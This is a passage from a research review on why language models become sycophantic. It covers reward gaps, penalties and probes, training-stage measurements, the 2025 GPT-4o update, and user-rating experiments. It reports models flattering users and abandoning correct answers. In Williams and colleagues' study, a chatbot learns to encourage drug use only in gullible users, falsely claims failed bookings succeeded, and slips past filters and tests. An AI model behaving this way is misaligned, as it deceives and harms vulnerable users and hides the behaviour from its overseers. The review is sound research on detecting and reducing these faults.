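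Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its RL began, so earlier training must explain part of its behaviour. Sharma and colleagues add that RL should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but the sycophancy remained.

### Sorting questions by their reward gap

An average over many questions can hide a rise in sycophancy on some and a fall on others. Shapira and colleagues separated the two by first measuring the reward gap on each question. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' published test set, in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons, with 0.4 billion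 to 7 billion parameters, then each scored all 128 answers.

On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar across the three reward models. Corrections had the higher reward on most prompts, as someone who trusts raters' accuracy would expect.

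Shapira and colleagues next ran best-of-N on the two groups of prompts separately, using a different model to write the answers. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one, as their theorems predict. The test is partly circular, because the reward model that sorted the prompts also picked the answers. It still shows that a gap measured on one model's answers predicts how selection will change another's, which a developer could use to find problems before training. The test involved no raters, so it provides little evidence about where the gaps came from.

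The 30–40% figure is rough. An instruction to support the user probably also makes answers more encouraging and assertive, and reward models may score that style higher whether or not the answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their templates, the user tentatively suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a failure. One of their example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour, so there is no error to correct.

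They also compared a publicly available model before and after PPO training, and it was sycophantic on a larger share of the full set of prompts after training. Because the comparison includes only two finished models, it measures sycophancy at only two levels of optimisation.

### When best-of-N and reinforcement learning disagree

The PPO result is a little surprising, because training might be expected to reduce sycophancy overall if the reward favours correction on most prompts. Training may have changed the model's answers more on prompts with a positive gap, either because those gaps were larger or because the starting model's answers to those prompts were more varied. The reward used in the PPO training may also have differed from the three that Shapira and colleagues measured.

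Papadatos and Freedman found a similar conflict in a more closely matched comparison. They used Starling-RM, an open reward model, and OpenChat-3.5, the language model that Starling's developers had trained against it with RL to produce Starling-LM. The models commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. When Starling-RM chose the best of N OpenChat comments, sycophancy clearly fell as N rose to 32. But Starling-LM was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat. Its comments were more positive than its neutral comments 70% of the time when the user claimed to like the poem and 7% of the time when the user claimed to dislike it.

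Mimicry sycophancy also fell under best-of-N and rose under RL in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, although the two methods started from different models there. This may be because RL can spread habits between prompts, as mentioned earlier. A model that RL rewards for agreeing elsewhere could carry the habit over to poems, whereas best-of-N can't spread habits because it leaves the model unchanged. Neither study tested this, and Starling-LM's increase was small enough that chance could explain it. If this explanation is right, best-of-N experiments may underestimate how sycophantic RL will make a model.

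RL runs that measure sycophancy throughout training would provide better evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models for 1,000 steps with GRPO, an RL algorithm, under 40 different rewards. Half of the rewards emphasised a value, such as mentorship, and half suppressed one. The two groups' levels of sycophancy moved steadily apart during training. By the end, 19 of the 20 models trained to emphasise a value were more sycophantic on average than a neutral baseline, and all 20 trained to suppress one were less so. The confidence intervals of 38 of the 40 models overlapped the baseline's, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single run. Because the rewards were deliberately varied, the experiment shows that training responds to the reward, but it does not show how strongly ordinary rater preferences affect sycophancy.

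Training on preference pairs can also increase or decrease sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested several open models after each training stage. They counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. OLMo-2 did this more often after DPO. Tülu-3 did it most often after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and less often after DPO.

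*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy emerged at the DPO stage in OLMo-3-7B, a later model of the same family. Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers each produced at least as much sycophancy when used in place of DPO, so the rise was not specific to DPO's objective.

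### A penalty on agreement

If a reward model pays for agreement, the obvious correction is to charge for it. Shapira and colleagues work out how large the charge should be. They require that the trained model agree with a user's false belief no more often than the starting model did. Many models would satisfy this, so they look for the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. Their Theorem 6 proves that training reaches this model if the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief. In the notation used earlier, that amount is

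$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \tau \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/τ) over the agreeing answers and over the rest. If every agreeing answer earns exactly δ more than every correction, λ equals δ and the penalty cancels the gap. If ordinary training would not have increased agreement, λ is zero. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities of any two agreeing answers as they were, and likewise for any two corrections, so training can still improve clarity or relevance within each group.

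When rewards vary within a group, the average gap is a poor guide to the penalty. In the earlier example of tactful and fawning answers, the formula gives a penalty of 0.30 at τ = 1 and 0.40 at τ = 0.1, although the average gap of −0.02 suggests that none is needed.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps *average* agreement from rising. This is weaker protection. Suppose a model initially agrees half the time on each of two prompts, with reward gaps of +0.4 and −0.2. At τ = 0.1, ordinary training raises its average agreement to 55%. A penalty of 0.1 restores the average to 50%, but the model now agrees 95% of the time on the first prompt and 5% on the second.

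Both versions of the penalty also leave in place any sycophancy the starting model had. Both apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know when that is. This is easy for questions with recorded answers, but the developer could also reward correct answers to those questions directly. It is difficult when neither the raters nor the developer can readily tell who is right.

Shapira and colleagues have not tried the penalty in training. They argue that reducing sycophancy is fairly straightforward once a developer can detect agreement reliably, because the developer can then penalise it directly. They think it matters more whether a minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one, and they leave this question to future work.

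### A probe inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a cruder penalty. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, and trained it to recognise sycophantic answers from the activations inside the reward model. The corrected reward is

$$\hat{r}(y) = r(y) - \lambda S(y)$$

where S is the probe's sycophancy score. They set λ so that, among answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

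The probe needed only 398 labelled examples. Some came from multiple-choice questions about opinions, where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained on these alone penalised all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added factual questions, where only agreement with a wrong user counted as sycophantic, along with open-ended questions and comments on poems. The resulting probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. It also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on political questions that were not in its training data.

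They tested the penalty on UltraRM, a reward model that is larger than Starling-RM and was trained on both human and synthetic preferences. OpenChat wrote comments on 300 poems, and best-of-N sampling chose from up to 32 comments per poem. Sycophancy increased with N under UltraRM's ordinary reward but decreased with N when the penalty was added. With Starling-RM, sycophancy already decreased as N grew, and the penalty made it decrease faster.

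The two reward models differ in both size and training data, so comparing them can't show whether human raters caused one of them to favour sycophancy. The one that didn't, Starling-RM, learned only from synthetic preferences. Papadatos and Freedman consider whether human raters explain the difference, but point out that the model that generated those synthetic preferences was itself sycophantic. They also suggest that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn a preference for sycophancy in competition with truthfulness.

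The penalty's success is encouraging but narrow. Comments on poems appeared in both the probe's training data and the final test, though the poems were different. The experiment used best-of-N, which cannot teach a model new ways to fool the probe, and it did not measure whether the comments became less useful. The formula also rewards answers with a negative sycophancy score, so strong optimisation might produce a model that is needlessly cold or contrary.

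*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) applies this kind of correction in RL, using a reward split into parts that each target a different failure under pressure from the user. Before RL, the model learns to imitate answers written without that pressure, so that the KL penalty holds it close to sensible behaviour. The KL coefficient had to be 0.2 because training collapsed at lower values. That is five times the 0.04 in Singhal and colleagues' main length experiments, though coefficients are hard to compare across rewards with different scales.

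Removing bad examples from the training data has worked less well. Blank and colleagues used a probe to find the preference pairs most responsible for sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B and removed up to 60,000 of them. Sycophancy barely changed, although the same technique worked against other behaviours.

### The difficulty of recognising agreement

All of these penalties depend on a detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that people often imply their opinions without stating them, and that a model can endorse a view just by choosing which facts to mention. This makes it hard to tell neutrality from soft endorsement. A detector that works well on ordinary answers may fail on the answers that optimisation produces, because training against it rewards any form of agreement it misses. The length penalties in the previous section had a similar problem when they pushed models towards overconfidence.

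Papadatos and Freedman had difficulty even with the narrower task of judging which of two comments on a poem is more positive. When they swapped the order of the comments, GPT-4 changed its verdict in 17.5% of cases. This rose to 27.5% when they asked it to reason first, though they tested only 20 poems. In the end, they asked GPT-4 twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. A specialised sentiment classifier was no better, since it scored "It's good, however it has flaws" as slightly more positive than "It's good".

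A model's internal activations may contain information that the text of its answers doesn't reveal. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed types of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the type 57.8% of the time. From the middle of the network onward, a linear classifier using the activations separated the types perfectly. This supports using probes over text-based judges, but the three types are responses to different inputs, so a probe might partly be recognising the situation. The separation also suggests that a probe trained on one type of sycophancy could miss the others.

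Researchers also disagree about what a detector should detect. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five main ways that studies measure sycophancy. They object that none of this research checks whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This omission matters most for flattery and comfort, where there may be no correct answer to compare with, and less when a model abandons a correct answer in arithmetic.

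### Sycophancy in recent models

Developers now test for sycophancy before releasing a model, but they don't always summarise the results as a rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report published with the model, lists sycophancy among the subjects of its alignment assessment. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. As that reservation implies, a less sycophantic model doesn't always show better judgement. The comparison gives the direction of change by Anthropic's own measures, but not how often users should expect flattery.

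The rates of sycophancy found in independent tests depend heavily on the method. Yao and colleagues report that in earlier research, chat models dropped a correct answer under pushback in 10% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. In Sharma and colleagues' test, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions, but this figure isn't comparable because admitting a mistake is different from switching to a wrong answer.

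Yao and colleagues' own tests cover open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of them from 2024. They used multiple-choice questions, counted only those the model had first answered correctly, and read the probabilities it assigned to each option. After preference training or other fine-tuning, the models behaved as follows on a broad set of academic questions:

| What the user does | Share of correct answers the model gives up |
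|---|---|
| Suggests a wrong answer along with the question | 12–52% |
| Suggests a wrong answer after the model has replied | 61–100% |
| Objects without an alternative, model least sure of its answer | Over 50% |
| Objects without an alternative, model surest of its answer | 6–52% |

The same wrong suggestion is far more effective as a reply than as part of the question. A test that only puts the suggestion in the question would therefore make these models look much more robust than they are in conversation. However, the answers were single letters, and models that reason before answering might behave differently.

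A low rate can also mislead because a model changes its answer only when the user's suggestion outweighs its initial preference. If the correct option leads the user's wrong one by 1 in log-odds and the suggestion shifts the log-odds by 1.5, the model switches. If training raises the lead to 5 and the shift to 3, the model keeps its answer, although the user now influences it twice as much. Yao and colleagues found that post-training increased these leads by a factor of about two to twenty, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The trained models therefore looked less sycophantic than their starting models when the suggestion came with the question, though the suggestions influenced them just as much. Larger leads also make a model's wrong answers harder for a user to correct.

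For this reason, Yao and colleagues compare models on questions where their initial preferences are equally strong. Qwen2.5 Instruct did better than most on this comparison. When the user replied with a wrong answer, it gave up about a quarter of the answers it had preferred most strongly, while Llama-3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct gave up nearly all of theirs. Qwen's training evidently helped, but the researchers can't identify which part. For Tülu-3, they can trace the improvement to the DPO stage, but they don't isolate the data or setting responsible.

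Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 can't show what caused the improvement either, because the two finished models may differ in many parts of their training. The best-known explanation from a developer is for an increase in sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of a 2025 GPT-4o update to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

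## Training on users' own ratings

A paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's question, under instructions about what to look for. A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging a reply to her own question, often one that has just agreed with her, and she can click for any reason. Developers still have strong reasons to use these clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that they are free, allow continuous training and suit a company that wants people to use its product more. In April 2025, OpenAI gave such clicks a larger role in training an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

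### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning against several reward signals at once. These measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the finished model. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including changes to memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It says the clicks probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

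A weighted sum of rewards can start to favor flattery like this even if none of its signals changes. In an invented example, the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than other answers, while the click signal scores them 0.4 higher. The starting model flatters in 10% of its answers, and τ is 0.05. The amplification formula gives the following results.

| Weight on user clicks | Net reward gap for flattery | Answers that flatter after training |
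|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 0.2% |
| 20% | −0.08 | 2% |
| 40% | +0.04 | 20% |
| 50% | +0.10 | 45% |

The reward favors flattery once users' clicks make up more than a third of it. Raising their weight from 20% to 40% makes flattery about nine times as common. Two changes that each look harmless in separate tests could also combine to make the reward favor flattery, which would fit OpenAI's account.

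Most of the tests before release favoured the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it relied on for release tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their clicks, preferences and usage with other people's. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on their response, although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Other testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

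Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed over 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the model and narrowed them down to the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that this team had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, which the formal testing had not identified as a problem.

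The A/B tests were a poor check on a model trained partly to win users' approval, since they mostly measured that approval again. They also selected for it further, because choosing the version users like best from a handful of candidates is a small best-of-N applied to whole models. This added to whatever effect users' ratings had already had in training.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

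### What the episode leaves unmeasured

The update is an imperfect natural experiment. The same product became more sycophantic within days of OpenAI changing the reward, but OpenAI made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company who examined what went into HH reached a firmer conclusion, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. The comparison version, a March update called GG, was not neutral. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries take to include GG.

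The bigger gap is that OpenAI has not published the weight of the new signal or how much more often the model flattered people. Reporting on the A/B tests shows that users preferred HH, but not by how much. It might have won 52% of comparisons or 70%. Without these figures, it is unclear whether training strongly amplified a slight preference or responded proportionately to a strong one. The episode does show that a reward based on users' clicks can be part of a change large enough for the public to notice, even at a company that already knew about the risk.

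OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, blamed a focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if people tire of flattery. But HH also did well on daily return, which is a longer-term measure than a click on one answer. People might come back to a model every day because it is useful to them or because it is very good at telling them what they want to hear.

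Users' later reactions are consistent with this, though it is hard to separate warmth from flattery here. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and had linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

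### How users rate a model that takes their side

Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. One of the two also varied how human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat.

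The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, style varied | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, supposed author varied | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
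| Real conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated the sycophantic model's responses about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model 6 to 9 per cent more. Their likelihood of returning was 13 per cent higher in both the first experiment and the live chat. These are percentages of an average score, so they don't mean that 13 per cent more people would come back, and participants only stated an intention. HH's A/B test recorded whether people actually returned, but nobody has published the figures.

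A win rate is more useful than a percentage for comparison with the rater datasets. The confidence interval in the live chat experiment implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normal, a random participant from the sycophantic group would have given a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. This is almost exactly how often the more agreeable answer won in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena once ties were excluded. The match is partly luck, because no participant compared two models directly, but it suggests that people's preference for a model that sides with them in a real quarrel can be as modest as the preference for agreeable answers in ordinary training data.

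The alternative to sycophancy was also unusually unpleasant. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report giving GPT-4o standing instructions in the live chat to treat the user's actions either as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable or as the opposite. The experiment therefore compared approval with disapproval and, as they acknowledge, had no neutral baseline. They explain that people often read supposedly neutral replies as support. A tactful model that raised the other person's side of the story might have lost by less than 59 to 41, or even won.

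Participants did not seem to recognise flattery, since they described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, sycophantic replies shifted participants' judgement more when participants saw the adviser as objective. If users mistake agreement for an impartial opinion, asking them to rate honesty instead of satisfaction may not remove the bias from their ratings.

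### When flattery costs trust

Other experiments have found the opposite effect on trust, or a more conditional one. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants did a three-part task and could follow ChatGPT's answers or skip them. The standard version was used and followed throughout by 47 people in its group, compared with 29 in the group that got sycophantic answers. Reported trust in language models also fell in that group between the start and end of the task, while it rose in the standard group.

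A likely reason the results conflict with Cheng and colleagues' is that the task asked for a final answer. Someone who catches a model endorsing a wrong answer learns that it is unreliable. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may never find out that the model was wrong, especially if the advice makes them less likely to hear the other side. If this is right, we should expect users to rate sycophantic responses lower when they can check the answer and higher when they can't.

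A model's manner also affects trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, varied both whether a model complimented users and whether it adapted its opinions to theirs. When its manner was neutral, people saw the agreement as authentic and trusted the model more. Compliments raised trust by making the model seem more like a social presence. These results give only mixed support to the claim that systems which rarely challenge a mistaken premise feel less trustworthy, though Shapira and colleagues cite both papers as evidence for it.

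These results and the reaction to HH suggest that users dislike flattery they notice. This gives developers some protection against the crudest flattery, but training on users' ratings could still favour a model whose agreement sounds sincere.

### Targeting the few users who reward it

The user preferences discussed so far were averages across users. Williams and colleagues studied what happens when nearly all users give sensible feedback but a few reward harmful answers. Language models, mostly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, took the place of real users, both talking to the chatbot and rating it.

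The chatbot was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round it talked to the simulated users, they gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved responses more likely. The training method was KTO, which resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot had been almost entirely well behaved at the start. It encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through, because users marked it down for admitting the error. It also agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

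Williams and colleagues then made the feedback more realistic in a therapy-like setting. They varied the share of "gameable" users, who would approve of harmful encouragement, while the rest gave feedback that favoured good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else appropriately.

The model distinguished gameable users from others by a description of the user's character at the start of each conversation. The descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users were independent and made their own decisions. Williams and colleagues report that the effect appeared even when the description didn't mention gullibility. The effect requires only a feature that correlates with approval of harmful answers.

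This is the same 2% error rate as in the argument from accuracy, but the errors are concentrated in recognisable people. Suppose encouragement gains one point with a gameable user and loses one with anyone else. A chatbot that treats all users alike would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation by encouraging everyone, so training would remove the habit. A chatbot that can recognise the gameable 2% can encourage only them, gaining a point with each and losing none with other users.

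Gameable users were probably easier to recognize in the simulation than they would be in life. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users before encouraging everyone who shows it raises the average rating. The experimenters built a consistent clue into each description, but real people give weaker ones. Several weak clues from a long conversation, or from a memory of earlier conversations, might together be enough. Williams and colleagues single out memory as a way for users to train a model, even unintentionally, to behave harmfully only with them. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

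The experiment can't show how many real users would reward such answers, because Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that determined what the simulated users liked. They concede that one of their settings is unrealistic, and say that experiments on real people would be costly and might be unethical. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough for a model to learn to give harmful answers. The experiment supports this, provided the model can recognise those users and sometimes gives a harmful answer by chance, which training can then reinforce.

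### Safeguards that missed the targeting

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of user feedback without the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the examples. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

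They also had GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and filter out those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed the filter, and the same filter could recognise that behaviour in the finished model. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which a rater would find much harder to mark as wrong. For example, it questioned whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

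The standard tests were no more reliable without the safety data. Williams and colleagues used two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test of toxic language. The scores often didn't change even when all the users in training were gameable, and when only 2% were, the scores were indistinguishable from the starting model's. The test prompts don't contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. A language model judge could detect the more blatant cases if it was given conversations like those in training, which only the developer has, but it often missed the subtler steering.

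Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. This protection weakens when raters hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's did for HH-RLHF, because their messages can reveal something about them.

### The person who wrote the prompt

A rater who wrote the prompt might also be more biased. Shapira and colleagues' author-coupling conjecture is that the resulting reward model and language model will be more sycophantic if the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers than if someone else does. Raters may favour an answer that supports the user out of politeness or sympathy, even when they don't share the user's belief. But they may also favour answers that match their own beliefs, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement, and a rater who wrote the prompt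 holds the belief that the model should correct.

An invented example shows how much self-agreement could matter. Suppose people who hold a misconception prefer an answer that agrees with it to a correction 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it do so 20% of the time. If one person in ten holds it, independent raters will choose the agreeing answer in 26% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of −1.05. Users who state the misconception in their own prompts will choose it 80% of the time, for a gap of +1.39. Training on these users' ratings would entrench an error that training on independent ratings would correct.

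Independent raters help much less when many people share the user's mistake. If six people in ten hold the misconception, independent raters choose the answer that agrees with it 56% of the time, and the gap is positive for them too. The conjecture therefore matters most for beliefs that few people other than the user hold. Personal quarrels are an example, because the user is often the only rater with a stake in having been right.

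Shapira and colleagues' experiments did not compare users who rate answers to their own prompts with independent raters. A direct test would give both groups the same prompts and pairs of answers, fit a reward model to each group's choices, and measure each model's reward gap on prompts that contain a false belief. Sympathy for the user would affect both groups, so the difference between the gaps would mostly reflect users agreeing with themselves and enjoying being flattered.

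The evidence is indirect and mixed. Chatbot Arena voters, who judge replies to their own prompts, strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, as the conjecture predicts. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers also talked to the model themselves, but they showed only a slight preference for agreement with such claims. They were paid to keep conversations going, so they may not have believed everything they typed, and self-agreement requires believing a claim as well as writing it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy raised quality ratings less among people discussing their own conflict than among people imagining that someone else's conflict was theirs. That doesn't fit a simple version of the conjecture, but a live chat differs from a single written reply, and an independent rater wouldn't normally imagine being the user.

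The GPT-4o update also fits the conjecture, because the clicks OpenAI added came from the people who had written the prompts. But clicks differ from paid ratings in other ways. Users follow no instructions, rate one answer at a time and mostly don't click, so those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. If any of these differences made the model more sycophantic, collecting the same thumbs-up ratings from people who hadn't written the prompts would not have prevented it.

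## Causes of the drift other than rater preferences

Sycophancy and length bias can test whether accurate raters prevent gaming of human feedback only if raters' preferences cause them, but both could have other causes. A model may already be sycophantic before it is trained on human preferences. A reward model may exaggerate its raters' preferences, and the training algorithm may favour long answers regardless of those preferences. Preference data can also pass on habits from the models that wrote the answers.

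### Early evidence on models without preference training

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's models for sycophancy, with and without RLHF. Each question gave a user's short biography and opinion, then asked whether the model agreed with a claim on the same subject. According to *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023), larger models agreed with the user much more often, the amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with no RLHF also agreed with the user. Perez and colleagues thought this worrying but perhaps to be expected, since online discussions often bring together people with similar views.

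The result startled nostalgebraist, because it is not obvious why a base model would predict that an assistant shares the user's opinions. On one of the same question sets, OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy, and larger ones showed no more than smaller ones. The base model davinci gave the user's side an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% would be neutral. The fine-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic. The earlier text-davinci-001 was much less sycophantic than text-davinci-002, although OpenAI had fine-tuned both with the same method.

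Readers commenting on nostalgebraist's post tried to explain the conflict. Perez's team had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability, but switching measures hardly changed the results. Copying Anthropic's prompt more closely raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered that of davinci-002, a newer base model, from 53.5% to 52.6%. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's "zero RLHF" models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez had said they had not. Differences in the pretraining text remain a plausible explanation, but nobody in the thread could test it.

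In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that agreement with users' opinions rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM base model, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example tasks and answers, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples may not teach a model to tell a user's opinions from a user's instructions. They reduced sycophancy by up to 10.0% by training on further examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion of it. The choice of training examples can therefore raise or lower sycophancy even when no rater compares answers.

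Preference training may still have an effect. During RL, one of the models in Perez's study became more sycophantic on two of the three measures that Sharma and colleagues later used.

### Following open models stage by stage

Researchers can now track sycophancy across the stages of training because some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues did this for three models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). They used Perez's opinion questions, the ELEPHANT test of social sycophancy, and SycEval, in which a user disputes a correct answer with increasing force. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

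| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer (SycEval) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Shares the user's opinion (Perez) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
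| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Social sycophancy had risen by 27 to 35 points by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role. One of the largest single increases on the opinion questions, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came after preference training, during RL on tasks with checkable answers.

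The effect of preference training looks larger when measured in odds than in percentage points. On the opinion questions, supervised fine-tuning multiplied Tülu 3's odds of agreeing by 2.2, and preference training then multiplied them by 2.1, so the two stages had about equal effects by that measure.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from others. Supervised examples scored about as high as preference examples in two of the three models, and they outnumbered preference examples by 7 to 43 times. But the number of examples is weak evidence of how much each stage contributes, because preference training uses the difference between two answers, and the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three models.

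The measured effect of training also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave up correct answers by 3 percentage points. Blank and colleagues tested the same stage of the same model with different questions and challenges and found a 20-point rise, from 12% to 32%. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that post-training as a whole made OLMo 3's standard chat version slightly less likely to back down than its base model.

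Yao and colleagues explain part of the older disagreement by distinguishing between following a claim in the prompt and backing down when a user simply objects. Base models already follow such claims, and they give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training mostly preserves that ranking. When a user objected, the base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave in more often than its base. Some of this increase appeared at supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The distinction doesn't explain nostalgebraist's results, though, because those came from the same questions that Perez used.

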